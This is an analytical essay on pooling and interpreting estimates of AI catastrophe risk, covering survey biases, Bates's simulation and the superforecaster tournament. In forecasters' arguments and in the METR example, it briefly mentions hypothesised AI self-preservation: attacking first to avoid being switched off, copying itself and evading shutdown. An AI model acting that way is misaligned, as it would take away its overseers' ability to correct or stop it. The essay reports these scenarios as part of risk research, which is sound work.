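Sevilla relies mainly on two large comparisons. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median, and it did even better after extremizing, which means raising the pooled odds to a power to move the result away from 50%. Later, a forum user, Simon M, analyzed 847 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. With equal weights, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds.

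The methods rank in the same order in both comparisons, but the differences are small. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the mean's score on the Metaculus questions from 0.138 to 0.122, twice the improvement from switching to the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla also concludes that weighting matters much more than the choice of average.

The geometric mean of odds may have performed best partly because Metaculus forecasters were too cautious, a habit that can be corrected. It usually gives a more extreme number than the mean, so it does better when forecasters as a group are too cautious. Metaculus forecasters were too cautious before 2020 and much less so afterwards.

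The bigger problem for AI catastrophe is that the Metaculus forecasts ran from 1% to 99%. The comparison therefore contains nothing like an answer of 0.00001%, and the pooling methods diverge when answers are that small. Brier scores also barely differ between very small forecasts. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the total and a forecast of 0.001% adds practically nothing, yet the two forecasts are six points apart on the scale used here. I would trust this evidence for pooling forecasts of elections, but I don't think it settles how to pool forecasts of extinction.

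Sevilla does not use the default in every case either. In the comments on the post, a reader asked how to pool estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different statistical distributions to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude. Sevilla thought the mean was more appropriate, because such a spread shows that the possibility of a very bad tail dominates the uncertainty, and advised reporting the median as well.

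AI researchers' answers fall between these cases. Much of their evidence is public, and they disagree largely about assumptions, such as how hard it will be to control systems more capable than people. This favours the mean, but many may have given a first impression, which is a reason to report the median too. For a scale score, I would start from the mean and give less weight to answers I had a specific reason to distrust. The geometric mean of odds instead reduces the influence of a high answer because other people gave very low ones.

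### One person's uncertainty about the inputs

The spread discussed so far is between people, but a single person can also be unsure about the inputs to a calculation, and the two are easy to confuse. The survey records the same 50% for someone who thinks the outcome is like a coin toss and someone who is torn between thinking the risk is 1% and thinking it is 99%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates first published in 2022 under the name Froolow, is a well-known attempt to deal with this kind of uncertainty. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for arguments that would change its view of AI. The essay puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence. The Future Fund's own figure was 15%.

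Bates started from Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires every one of a series of steps to happen. In an online survey, 42 readers of forums interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, and 14 of them considered themselves experts to some degree. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one took a randomly chosen respondent's answer separately for each step and multiplied those answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations.

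Multiplication makes low answers count for more than high ones. Six steps at 60% each give a probability of 4.7%. If one step falls to 10%, the result drops to 0.8%, but if one rises to 100%, the result is only 7.8%. Just over half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 forecasts was 1.6%, and their ordinary mean was 9.65%. The scores are 14.4 and 16.0.

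Critics objected to the headline figure of 1.6%, arguing that decisions depend on the mean of the distribution. Bates' results include a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than the headline figure. If the distribution describes chances that someone believes in, the probability of catastrophe is its mean, 9.65%. Bates defended the geometric mean of odds as one reasonable summary but did not insist on it, and said that the shape of the distribution was the main point.

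Taking the mean also removes most of the surprise. When the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Multiplying the survey's mean answers for each step gives 9.74%, nearly the same as the 9.65% from the simulation. Modelling the uncertainty showed Bates how the risk might be distributed, but it barely changed the number that belongs in the scale formula.

The other serious objection is to mixing answers from different people. If one respondent gives 20% for each of six steps and another gives 90%, their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer from either person at random, the mean for each step is 55%, and the product of the six means is 2.8%. Mixing cuts the estimated risk by a factor of almost ten because it creates imaginary respondents who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic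 about others for no reason.

The real answers were less closely linked than that, but mixing still lowered both averages. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together, the mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% after mixing, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. These comparisons are rough because some respondents skipped questions. Mixing would be justified if one person's answers were linked only by temperament. If the links reflect something real, such as a belief that very capable systems would be both harder to align and harder to contain, mixing discards that information.

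In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers models in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. He argues that, because of how the layers depend on each other, someone with no view about any of them should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

The distribution is still useful. A funder who faces an even chance of a 1% risk and a 19% risk has the same mean, 10%, as one who is sure of 10%, but has much more to gain from research that reveals which risk is the real one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, goes further and recommends tools for handling uncertainty that don't use a probability. These may well be better for making policy, but the scale formula still requires a single p.

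### Answers to different questions

Published estimates often split the risk into parts, and it's tempting to take the median for each part and combine them. This can go badly wrong. Suppose three people give these probabilities for two outcomes that can't both happen:

| Person | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
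| C | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Median | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| Mean | 5% | 4.7% | 9.7% |

The medians of the parts add up to 5%, but the median total is 11%. Different people are in the middle for different questions, and adding the medians leaves out the high probabilities that A and C each give to a different outcome. The means of the parts do add up to the mean total, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

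Pooling is more error-prone when the pooled answers are then multiplied. Suppose the same three people put the chance of advanced AI this century at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 5%, 40% and 80%. The medians are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%, but the three people's own products are 4.5%, 20% and 8%, with a median of 8%. The means have the same problem. They multiply to 20.8%, while the mean of the products is 10.8%. Both figures are too high because the people who think advanced AI is most likely also think it is least likely to cause catastrophe. If they thought it most likely to cause catastrophe, multiplying the means would give too low a figure.

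It is safest to calculate each person's overall probability before pooling, but this requires the same people to answer every part. That is often impossible with the AI Impacts surveys, because random subsets of respondents get different questions. Multiplying two medians from those surveys may give a probability that no respondent believes.

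## Self-selection and response bias among people who report high probabilities

A group can report a high probability of AI catastrophe partly because people with low estimates never joined it. Pooling methods take the group's answers as given, so they don't correct for this.

Published surveys can miss low estimates for four reasons. People who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it, so surveys of the field leave many of them out. The people who run a survey also choose whom to invite, and they often choose acquaintances. Some of those invited do not respond, which can cause non-response bias, and others respond but do not allow their answers to be published.

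No single remedy works for all of these biases. More reminders or better pay can raise a response rate, but even a survey that every AI safety researcher answered would leave out people who considered the arguments, found them weak and went to work on something else. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that everyone the interviewer approached was already "at least somewhat bought into the idea" that AI is an existential risk.

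### Samples of people who were already worried

In February 2026 the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers on AI safety and existential risk. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

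The question covered every cause of catastrophe, not only AI, so these figures are somewhat too high for a score about AI alone. Some respondents also read "disempowerment" in a way that doesn't fit the formula. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that this might not make the future bad.

A commenter on the results objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the same community, and then polled them. One of the organisers accepted the point about outlook but doubted that the memos had much influence, because many guests had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed groups who did not share that outlook, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The median would probably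 rise without the researchers and fall without the campaigners.

A 2021 survey shows how much results can depend on who is invited. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres. Forty-four (about 38%) replied. They gave a median probability of 20% and a mean of about 30% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. They gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% for the same loss happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

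On the question about AI systems, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80%, compared with 28% for those who named another employer. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were only slightly more likely to reply than others. The decision to invite so many of them affected the result more than their higher response rate did.

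Around the same time, other researchers surveyed 75 people from a wider range of organisations, only one of whom named MIRI as an employer. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers. But respondents chose from a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Nobody can say how much of the gap between the two surveys came from the menu and how much from who was surveyed, but a reader who knew only that each was "a survey of AI safety researchers" could have ended up with an estimate of 10% or 30%, depending on which one they read.

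Even people in the field can overestimate how worried their colleagues are. In 2017, the MIRI survey's author predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the survey's question about technical research. Among respondents from those organisations, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of a Harvard audience at a March 2026 public lecture on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody in the audience was invited individually. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of the book, gave the talk and wrote up the survey with Greg Kestin, the moderator. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the questions both before and after. Before the talk, the median estimate among those 89 was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was about 50%.

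The question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", a clause that AI Impacts does not use. This makes the answers closer to a no-intervention baseline than to an unconditional estimate. But some of the gap between this audience and AI researchers must come from who attended, because the audience also stood out on a question without the clause. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. With the same wording, 70% of US voters agreed in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

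Those percentages give a rough estimate of how strong the selection was. The odds of agreeing were 93 to 7 (about 13 to 1) in the audience and 70 to 30 (about 2.3 to 1) among US voters. If the audience came from a population like US voters, people who agreed were nearly six times as likely to end up in the sample as people who did not. If it came from a population like the undergraduates, they were about twenty times as likely. Both figures are too high if the public became more concerned between the polls and the lecture.

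In autumn 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All four kinds of selection affect these interviews. According to smartmania.cz, Palisade acknowledges in its FAQ that the sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also reports. Irving's figure scores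 17.4 and Nanda's at least 16. An average of the two would be meaningless, but the interviews show that some people with inside knowledge of the leading companies hold such views.

These are the uncapped scores for the samples that have averages, with the broadest survey of AI researchers for comparison:

| Sample | Median (score) | Mean (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026, all causes | 25% (16.8) | 34% (17.1) |
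| MIRI survey, 2021, systems not doing what deployers intended | 30% (17.0) | 40% (17.2) |
| Wider safety survey, 2021 | 10% (16) | 23% (16.7) |
| Harvard audience, 2026, before the talk | 50% (17.4) | 50% (17.4) |
| AI Impacts, 2024, three variants combined | 10% (16) | 18.2% (16.5) |

80,000 Hours caps scores at 16, so every entry in this table would get the same score under its system. The choice between the safety leaders and the AI researchers of 2024 therefore matters only to someone who uses uncapped scores or suspects that selection has inflated the AI researchers' answers too.

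### How far a biased sample can move the score

Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried and put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, while 800 are unworried and put it at 2%. The true mean is 7.6% and the true median is 2%. Suppose a tenth of the unworried researchers answer a survey, which gives 80 replies. If worried researchers are three times as likely to answer, they send 60 replies. If they are five times as likely, they send 100 and outnumber the unworried respondents.

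| How likely worried people are to answer, compared with others | Worried share of replies | Mean (score) | Median (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% | 7.6% (15.8) | 2% (14.6) |
| Three times as likely | 43% | 14.0% (16.3) | 2% (14.6) |
| Five times as likely | 56% | 17.6% (16.5) | 30% (17.0) |

If worried people are three times as likely to respond as others, the mean nearly doubles, but that raises the score by only about half a point, and the median does not change. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but a strong enough bias can shift it sharply. Once worried people are more than four times as likely to respond, they become the majority of respondents and the median rises from 2% to 30%, which adds 2.4 points to the score.

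If nobody is more than r times as likely to reply as anybody else, the mean of the replies is at most r times the true mean. This limit holds for any spread of opinion, not just for two distinct groups. The score can then be too high by at most 2 log10(r), which is 0.95 points for a ratio of three and 1.4 for a ratio of five. A ratio of twenty, the higher of the two estimates for the Harvard audience, would allow an error of 2.6 points.

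### Whether worried researchers inflate the AI Impacts results

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often point to their low response rates. In a forum debate about the 2023 round, one critic noted that several leading medical journals ask for response rates of at least 60%, and argued that a survey with a rate of 15% should hardly change anyone's mind. AI Impacts replies that low rates are normal for surveys of this kind. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and concluded that surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons answer the complaint that AI Impacts did a poor job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased.

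In the worst case, every researcher who did not answer in 2023 was certain that the risk was zero. With a response rate of 15%, the mean among everyone invited would then be 15% of 16.2%, or 2.4%, and the score would fall from 16.4 to 14.8. For 2024, with a response rate of 10%, the mean would be 1.8% and the score 14.5. Even this implausible assumption lowers the score by no more than two points. The median would be zero in both years, so anyone who relies on the median needs some reason to believe that non-respondents are not very different from respondents.

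According to *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, if researchers concerned about the risk were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share who put at least 10% on a very bad outcome would be about 20%, not the 40% in the survey. The paper finds even a ratio of two hard to believe, because the survey was presented as being about progress in AI. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups, such as academia and industry, were about 1.5 to 1.

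If the response-rate ratio is three, the 2023 mean of 16.2% implies a true mean of at least 5.4% and a score of at least 15.5. If the ratio is 1.5, the true mean is at least 10.8% and the score is at least 16.1. The 2024 median is much more sensitive to response bias. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so if they were 5% more likely to reply than the other 49%, the true median was below 10%.

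The ratio is probably small, judging by how people came to take part. AI Impacts wrote individually to each researcher, offered most of them $50, and described the subject as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages without answering, and extinction first appears on the third. Many people who disliked the subject would therefore have discovered it after starting, yet 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median in 2023 would still have been 5%.

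Some people must have guessed the subject anyway, since the invitation linked to earlier surveys and four respondents in 2024 mentioned Katja Grace by name in their comments. In 2022, AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, including MIRI's, and saw no consistent effect on response rates, though it concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

AI safety researchers are probably more willing to respond than most, but their overrepresentation can't explain the whole result. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents asked said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the answer a safety researcher would be most likely to give. Even if everyone in that group had put the risk at 100%, the mean among the other respondents would have been about 6.6%, which gives a score of 15.6.

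The median of 5% among people who had thought little about the subject is harder to attribute to self-selection, but it does not exclude a milder bias. Even among such people, researchers who feel vaguely uneasy about AI might be slightly more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future than those who find such questions silly. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them objected to possible consequences of the research, such as support for slowing AI down. Some sceptics evidently do decline on purpose, but 12 people out of thousands are too few to estimate how many.

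Other gaps in the sample may have lowered the result. People who earned their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and those who did respond gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population.

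Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the 2024 round. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' explanation that these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its list. Their absence lowers the result only if they are more worried than other researchers, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Palisade interviews and recent resignations suggest some are very worried, but these are the people most willing to speak. In 2023, the medians in industry and academia were both at least 5%, though most people in industry do not work at a leading company.

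AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. Higher payments may not persuade people who would otherwise ignore the survey, since Grace has said that an earlier offer of $100 did not raise the response rate. A cheaper test would compare people who replied at once with those who replied only after several reminders. In 2022 the response rate was 8–9% before the reminders and about 17% after, so the two groups should be similar in size. If the late respondents gave much lower probabilities, people who never replied would probably give even lower ones.

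### Does study make people worried, or worry make them study?

Even if every safety researcher responded to a survey, the results would still be affected by who chooses to enter the field. Suppose that AI researchers go into safety if they already put the risk at 10% or more, and that they learn nothing afterwards that changes their estimates. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of the respondents who gave at least 10% also gave at least 25%. A group recruited this way would therefore have a median of about 25%, the same as the leaders at the 2026 summit. The match may be a coincidence, particularly as the questions differ. But selection alone could produce the summit's median, so the median by itself is not evidence that the leaders know more than other researchers.

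Self-selection doesn't show that AI safety specialists are wrong. Many earthquake researchers chose their subject because they thought it important, yet we still trust them about earthquakes, mainly because they have checked their methods against events. AI safety specialists cannot yet do that for extinction, so it is more important to know whether their views came from their studies or preceded them.

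In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 people how well they knew certain AI safety terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about risk. One term was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

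Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is weak support for this, because such knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation may also come from the safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and had mostly taken part in the same fellowship programme as Field. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they differed from everyone else as much in their knowledge of the term as in their opinion, that would produce a correlation of about −0.18 even if knowledge and opinion were unrelated within each group.

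Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. He acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

His survey also included an experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. This counts against the idea that a few minutes' reading changes experts' minds, but 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also provides little evidence about the effect of months of study.

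The Harvard results seem to point the other way. After the event, 60% of those who had known only a little about the subject chose a higher probability than before, and none chose a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But everyone heard the same speaker, and there was no comparison group that heard a different one. Newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree, even though the poll was anonymous, and the change in their views may have been temporary.

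Before that event, familiarity and estimated risk had no significant correlation. Self-selection could have hidden a connection, so this result doesn't establish that study makes no difference. People who already knew the arguments might attend out of professional interest, while those who knew little were more likely to need another reason, such as being worried. An audience of informed people and worried newcomers can show no link between knowledge and worry even if the two are correlated in the wider population.

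Following people over time would give better evidence. Researchers could ask new doctoral students for a probability before they choose a speciality and again several years later. If future safety researchers already gave high estimates at the start, concern led to familiarity. If they started out like everyone else and their estimates rose as they studied, familiarity probably led to concern. The second survey would need to include people who had left AI safety for other work, because a field can become more worried without anyone changing their mind if its sceptics keep quitting. A course with more applicants than places could provide stronger evidence by choosing students by lottery, since the accepted and rejected applicants would then differ only by chance.

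A lottery would show whether the course changes opinions, but not whether it makes them more accurate, because a course that teaches one side well will persuade people even if that side is wrong. A partial check is to ask both groups to forecast events in the next year or two, such as the results of safety tests on new AI models, and compare their accuracy. Someone who understands AI risk better should have some advantage on these questions, though we would learn only a little about extinction from the results.

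### Conformity and money

People also adjust what they say to suit those around them, and AI researchers belong to communities with different norms. An answer of 1% would seem odd at a summit on existential risk, and 50% would seem at least as odd in much of academic machine learning. One respondent to an earlier survey of safety and strategy researchers recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things he thought many respected colleagues would give 10%. He gave his real numbers in the survey, but noticed that he tended to quote lower ones in conversation with people he thought high ones would put off.

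Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described something similar among executives. In The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity*, he says that many of them use sensible-sounding words with the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account, and people may have been franker with him because they knew he was worried. An earlier report, for which lab employees spoke anonymously, is consistent with it. Its authors told TIME that they had become a "clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their employers' course would avoid catastrophe, but the people who approach a clearing house are those with concerns to report.

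If researchers routinely understate their fears in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than signed statements. The 2021 MIRI survey gave higher numbers than most public estimates by people in the field, but three other anonymous surveys, including the first AI Impacts round, gave lower ones. Respondents to the MIRI survey also knew who was asking, and some had probably read the forum discussion that prompted it, in which its author argued that the risk was high. Anonymous respondents don't have to please the public, but they can still feel pressure to give the answer they think the survey's author wants or a sensible colleague would give.

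Financial interest is just as hard to correct for, because its direction is often unclear. An AI company may gain from playing down the danger to avoid regulation, or from playing it up to make its product seem powerful. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers of the Palisade interviews to distrust what she says because the lab pays her. Safety researchers and the charities that employ them depend on donors who take the risk seriously. Academics who build AI systems would lose funding and prestige if the public saw their work as a threat to everyone's life. AI Impacts says it has found funding easily and so has little reason to please its donors. That eases the concern about deliberate distortion more than the concern about which projects donors choose to support.

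A researcher who gives up a well-paid job over the danger probably means what they say, and so does one who remains sceptical in a department where everyone else is alarmed. Holding a view despite personal disadvantage is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere estimate can still be wrong by a factor of ten, and the scale score depends on how accurate the probability is.

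## Superforecasters against experts: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters have a record of forecasting other things, though nobody has one for extinctions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the hope was that people with knowledge and people with forecasting skill would talk until they converged on good estimates. On AI they finished far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

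### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October. To find experts, the institute contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and analysts chose among them based on their publications and work history. Thirty-two of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run dangers in general.

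Over four stages, participants wrote detailed reasons for their forecasts and revised both in teams. Superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments only after months of work. Prizes rewarded good explanations as well as accurate forecasts, to encourage people to share their best arguments.

Accurate forecasts are easy to reward when the outcome is known within a few years, but a prize for the best forecast about 2100 would come too late for most of the winners. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback among the reasons why ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, earning a higher score the closer those predictions were.

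Someone who believed the risk was 10% but expected the superforecasters to say 0.5% could enter both numbers without penalty. The rationale for this scoring is that people have to think carefully about a question to guess what other careful people will conclude. But the score compares people only with each other, so a shared mistake scores as well as a shared insight.

The tournament's questions defined extinction to include any case in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000. The questions about global catastrophe used the institute's usual 10% threshold. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control that most people survive.

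### The forecasts and the arguments behind them

The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report these medians, which come from 88 superforecasters and, depending on the question, 29 or 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
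| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagreed about the timing of the risk as well as its size. Going by the medians, superforecasters placed over 90% of the century's extinction risk after 2050, while experts placed a little under two-thirds of it after that date.

Estimates also varied widely within each group. The fifth of AI experts with the best reciprocal scores (only five people) gave a median probability of extinction by 2100 of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. The corresponding fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Both subgroups would have counted as sceptical in the other samples discussed so far.

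Each team's write-up gives the main reasons for its members' high and low forecasts. Forecasters who gave low probabilities argued that to kill all but 5,000 people, an AI would have to reach the Sahara, small islands and uncontacted tribes. One team thought it would have no more reason to do so than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Others expected armies to fight back, or governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Forecasters who gave high probabilities replied that an AI able to improve itself might develop weapons nobody has thought of, or might attack first to avoid being switched off. They added that it might also kill people as a side effect, for instance by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

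The logistical argument is much stronger against extinction than against disempowerment, because a system could take control of the world's governments and industry without reaching everyone on remote islands. For someone who thinks a permanent loss of control is about as bad as extinction, 0.38% is therefore too low a value of p, even if the superforecasters were right about extinction. The forecasts are unconditional estimates, since several teams cited safety research and regulation as reasons for lower numbers.

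The superforecasters still made AI a priority despite giving it a low probability of causing catastrophe. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put AI second to nuclear war only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks. The institute attributes this to their seeing work on AI as underfunded. In the three-factor framework, underfunding counts towards neglectedness and is no reason to raise the scale score.

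### Why debate changed so little

Karger and colleagues call the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already thought. They argue that confirming existing views becomes easier as the risk of being embarrassed by the outcome falls. In support, they report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be about the long run.

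The second result is a mistake, since the others' answers were available to check. The first need not be one, because someone who expects AI to look harmless until it becomes far more capable than people would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Fatigue may also have contributed. One participant recalled that by the time the two groups met, people had been working on the tournament for months and no longer had to post in the discussions.

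Some of the gap came from different expectations about when advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. These starting points differ from the headline medians because only some people took part. The assumption narrowed the ratio between the groups from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement remained. The comparison is rough because the later question did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

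When the date was moved from 2100 to 2200 under the same assumption, superforecasters gave 3% and experts gave 7%, a little more than twice as high. Many superforecasters apparently thought that general AI could exist for decades before it became dangerous enough to end humanity.

### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single subject. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

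The sceptics started with a reading list on existential risk from AI. The participants then debated on a private forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which for this study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

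| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher probability than the most worried sceptic. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how politicians and the public had reacted to OpenAI's newly released GPT-4, so the debate itself changed forecasts even less than the table suggests.

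The final medians correspond to scores of 12.2 and 16.6. The gap between them is more than twice the gap between the tournament's two groups, mainly because the institute chose people for their disagreement. Neither score represents superforecasters or experts in general.

The most original part of the study was its search for "cruxes", questions that will be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Each participant estimated how likely the event in each question was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event happened.

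Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person whose estimate is 25% and who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The average of those two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%, because anyone who expects their estimate to fall on average should lower it now. A crux can still be expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates if the sceptic's would rise when the event happens and the worried person's would fall when it doesn't.

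One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two sides disagree far more about what will happen by 2100 than about what they expect to see by 2030.

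They also agreed on more than one would guess from their headline numbers. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included halving the population and making people's lives miserable as well as extinction, so neither figure belongs in the formula. Much of the disagreement was evidently about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

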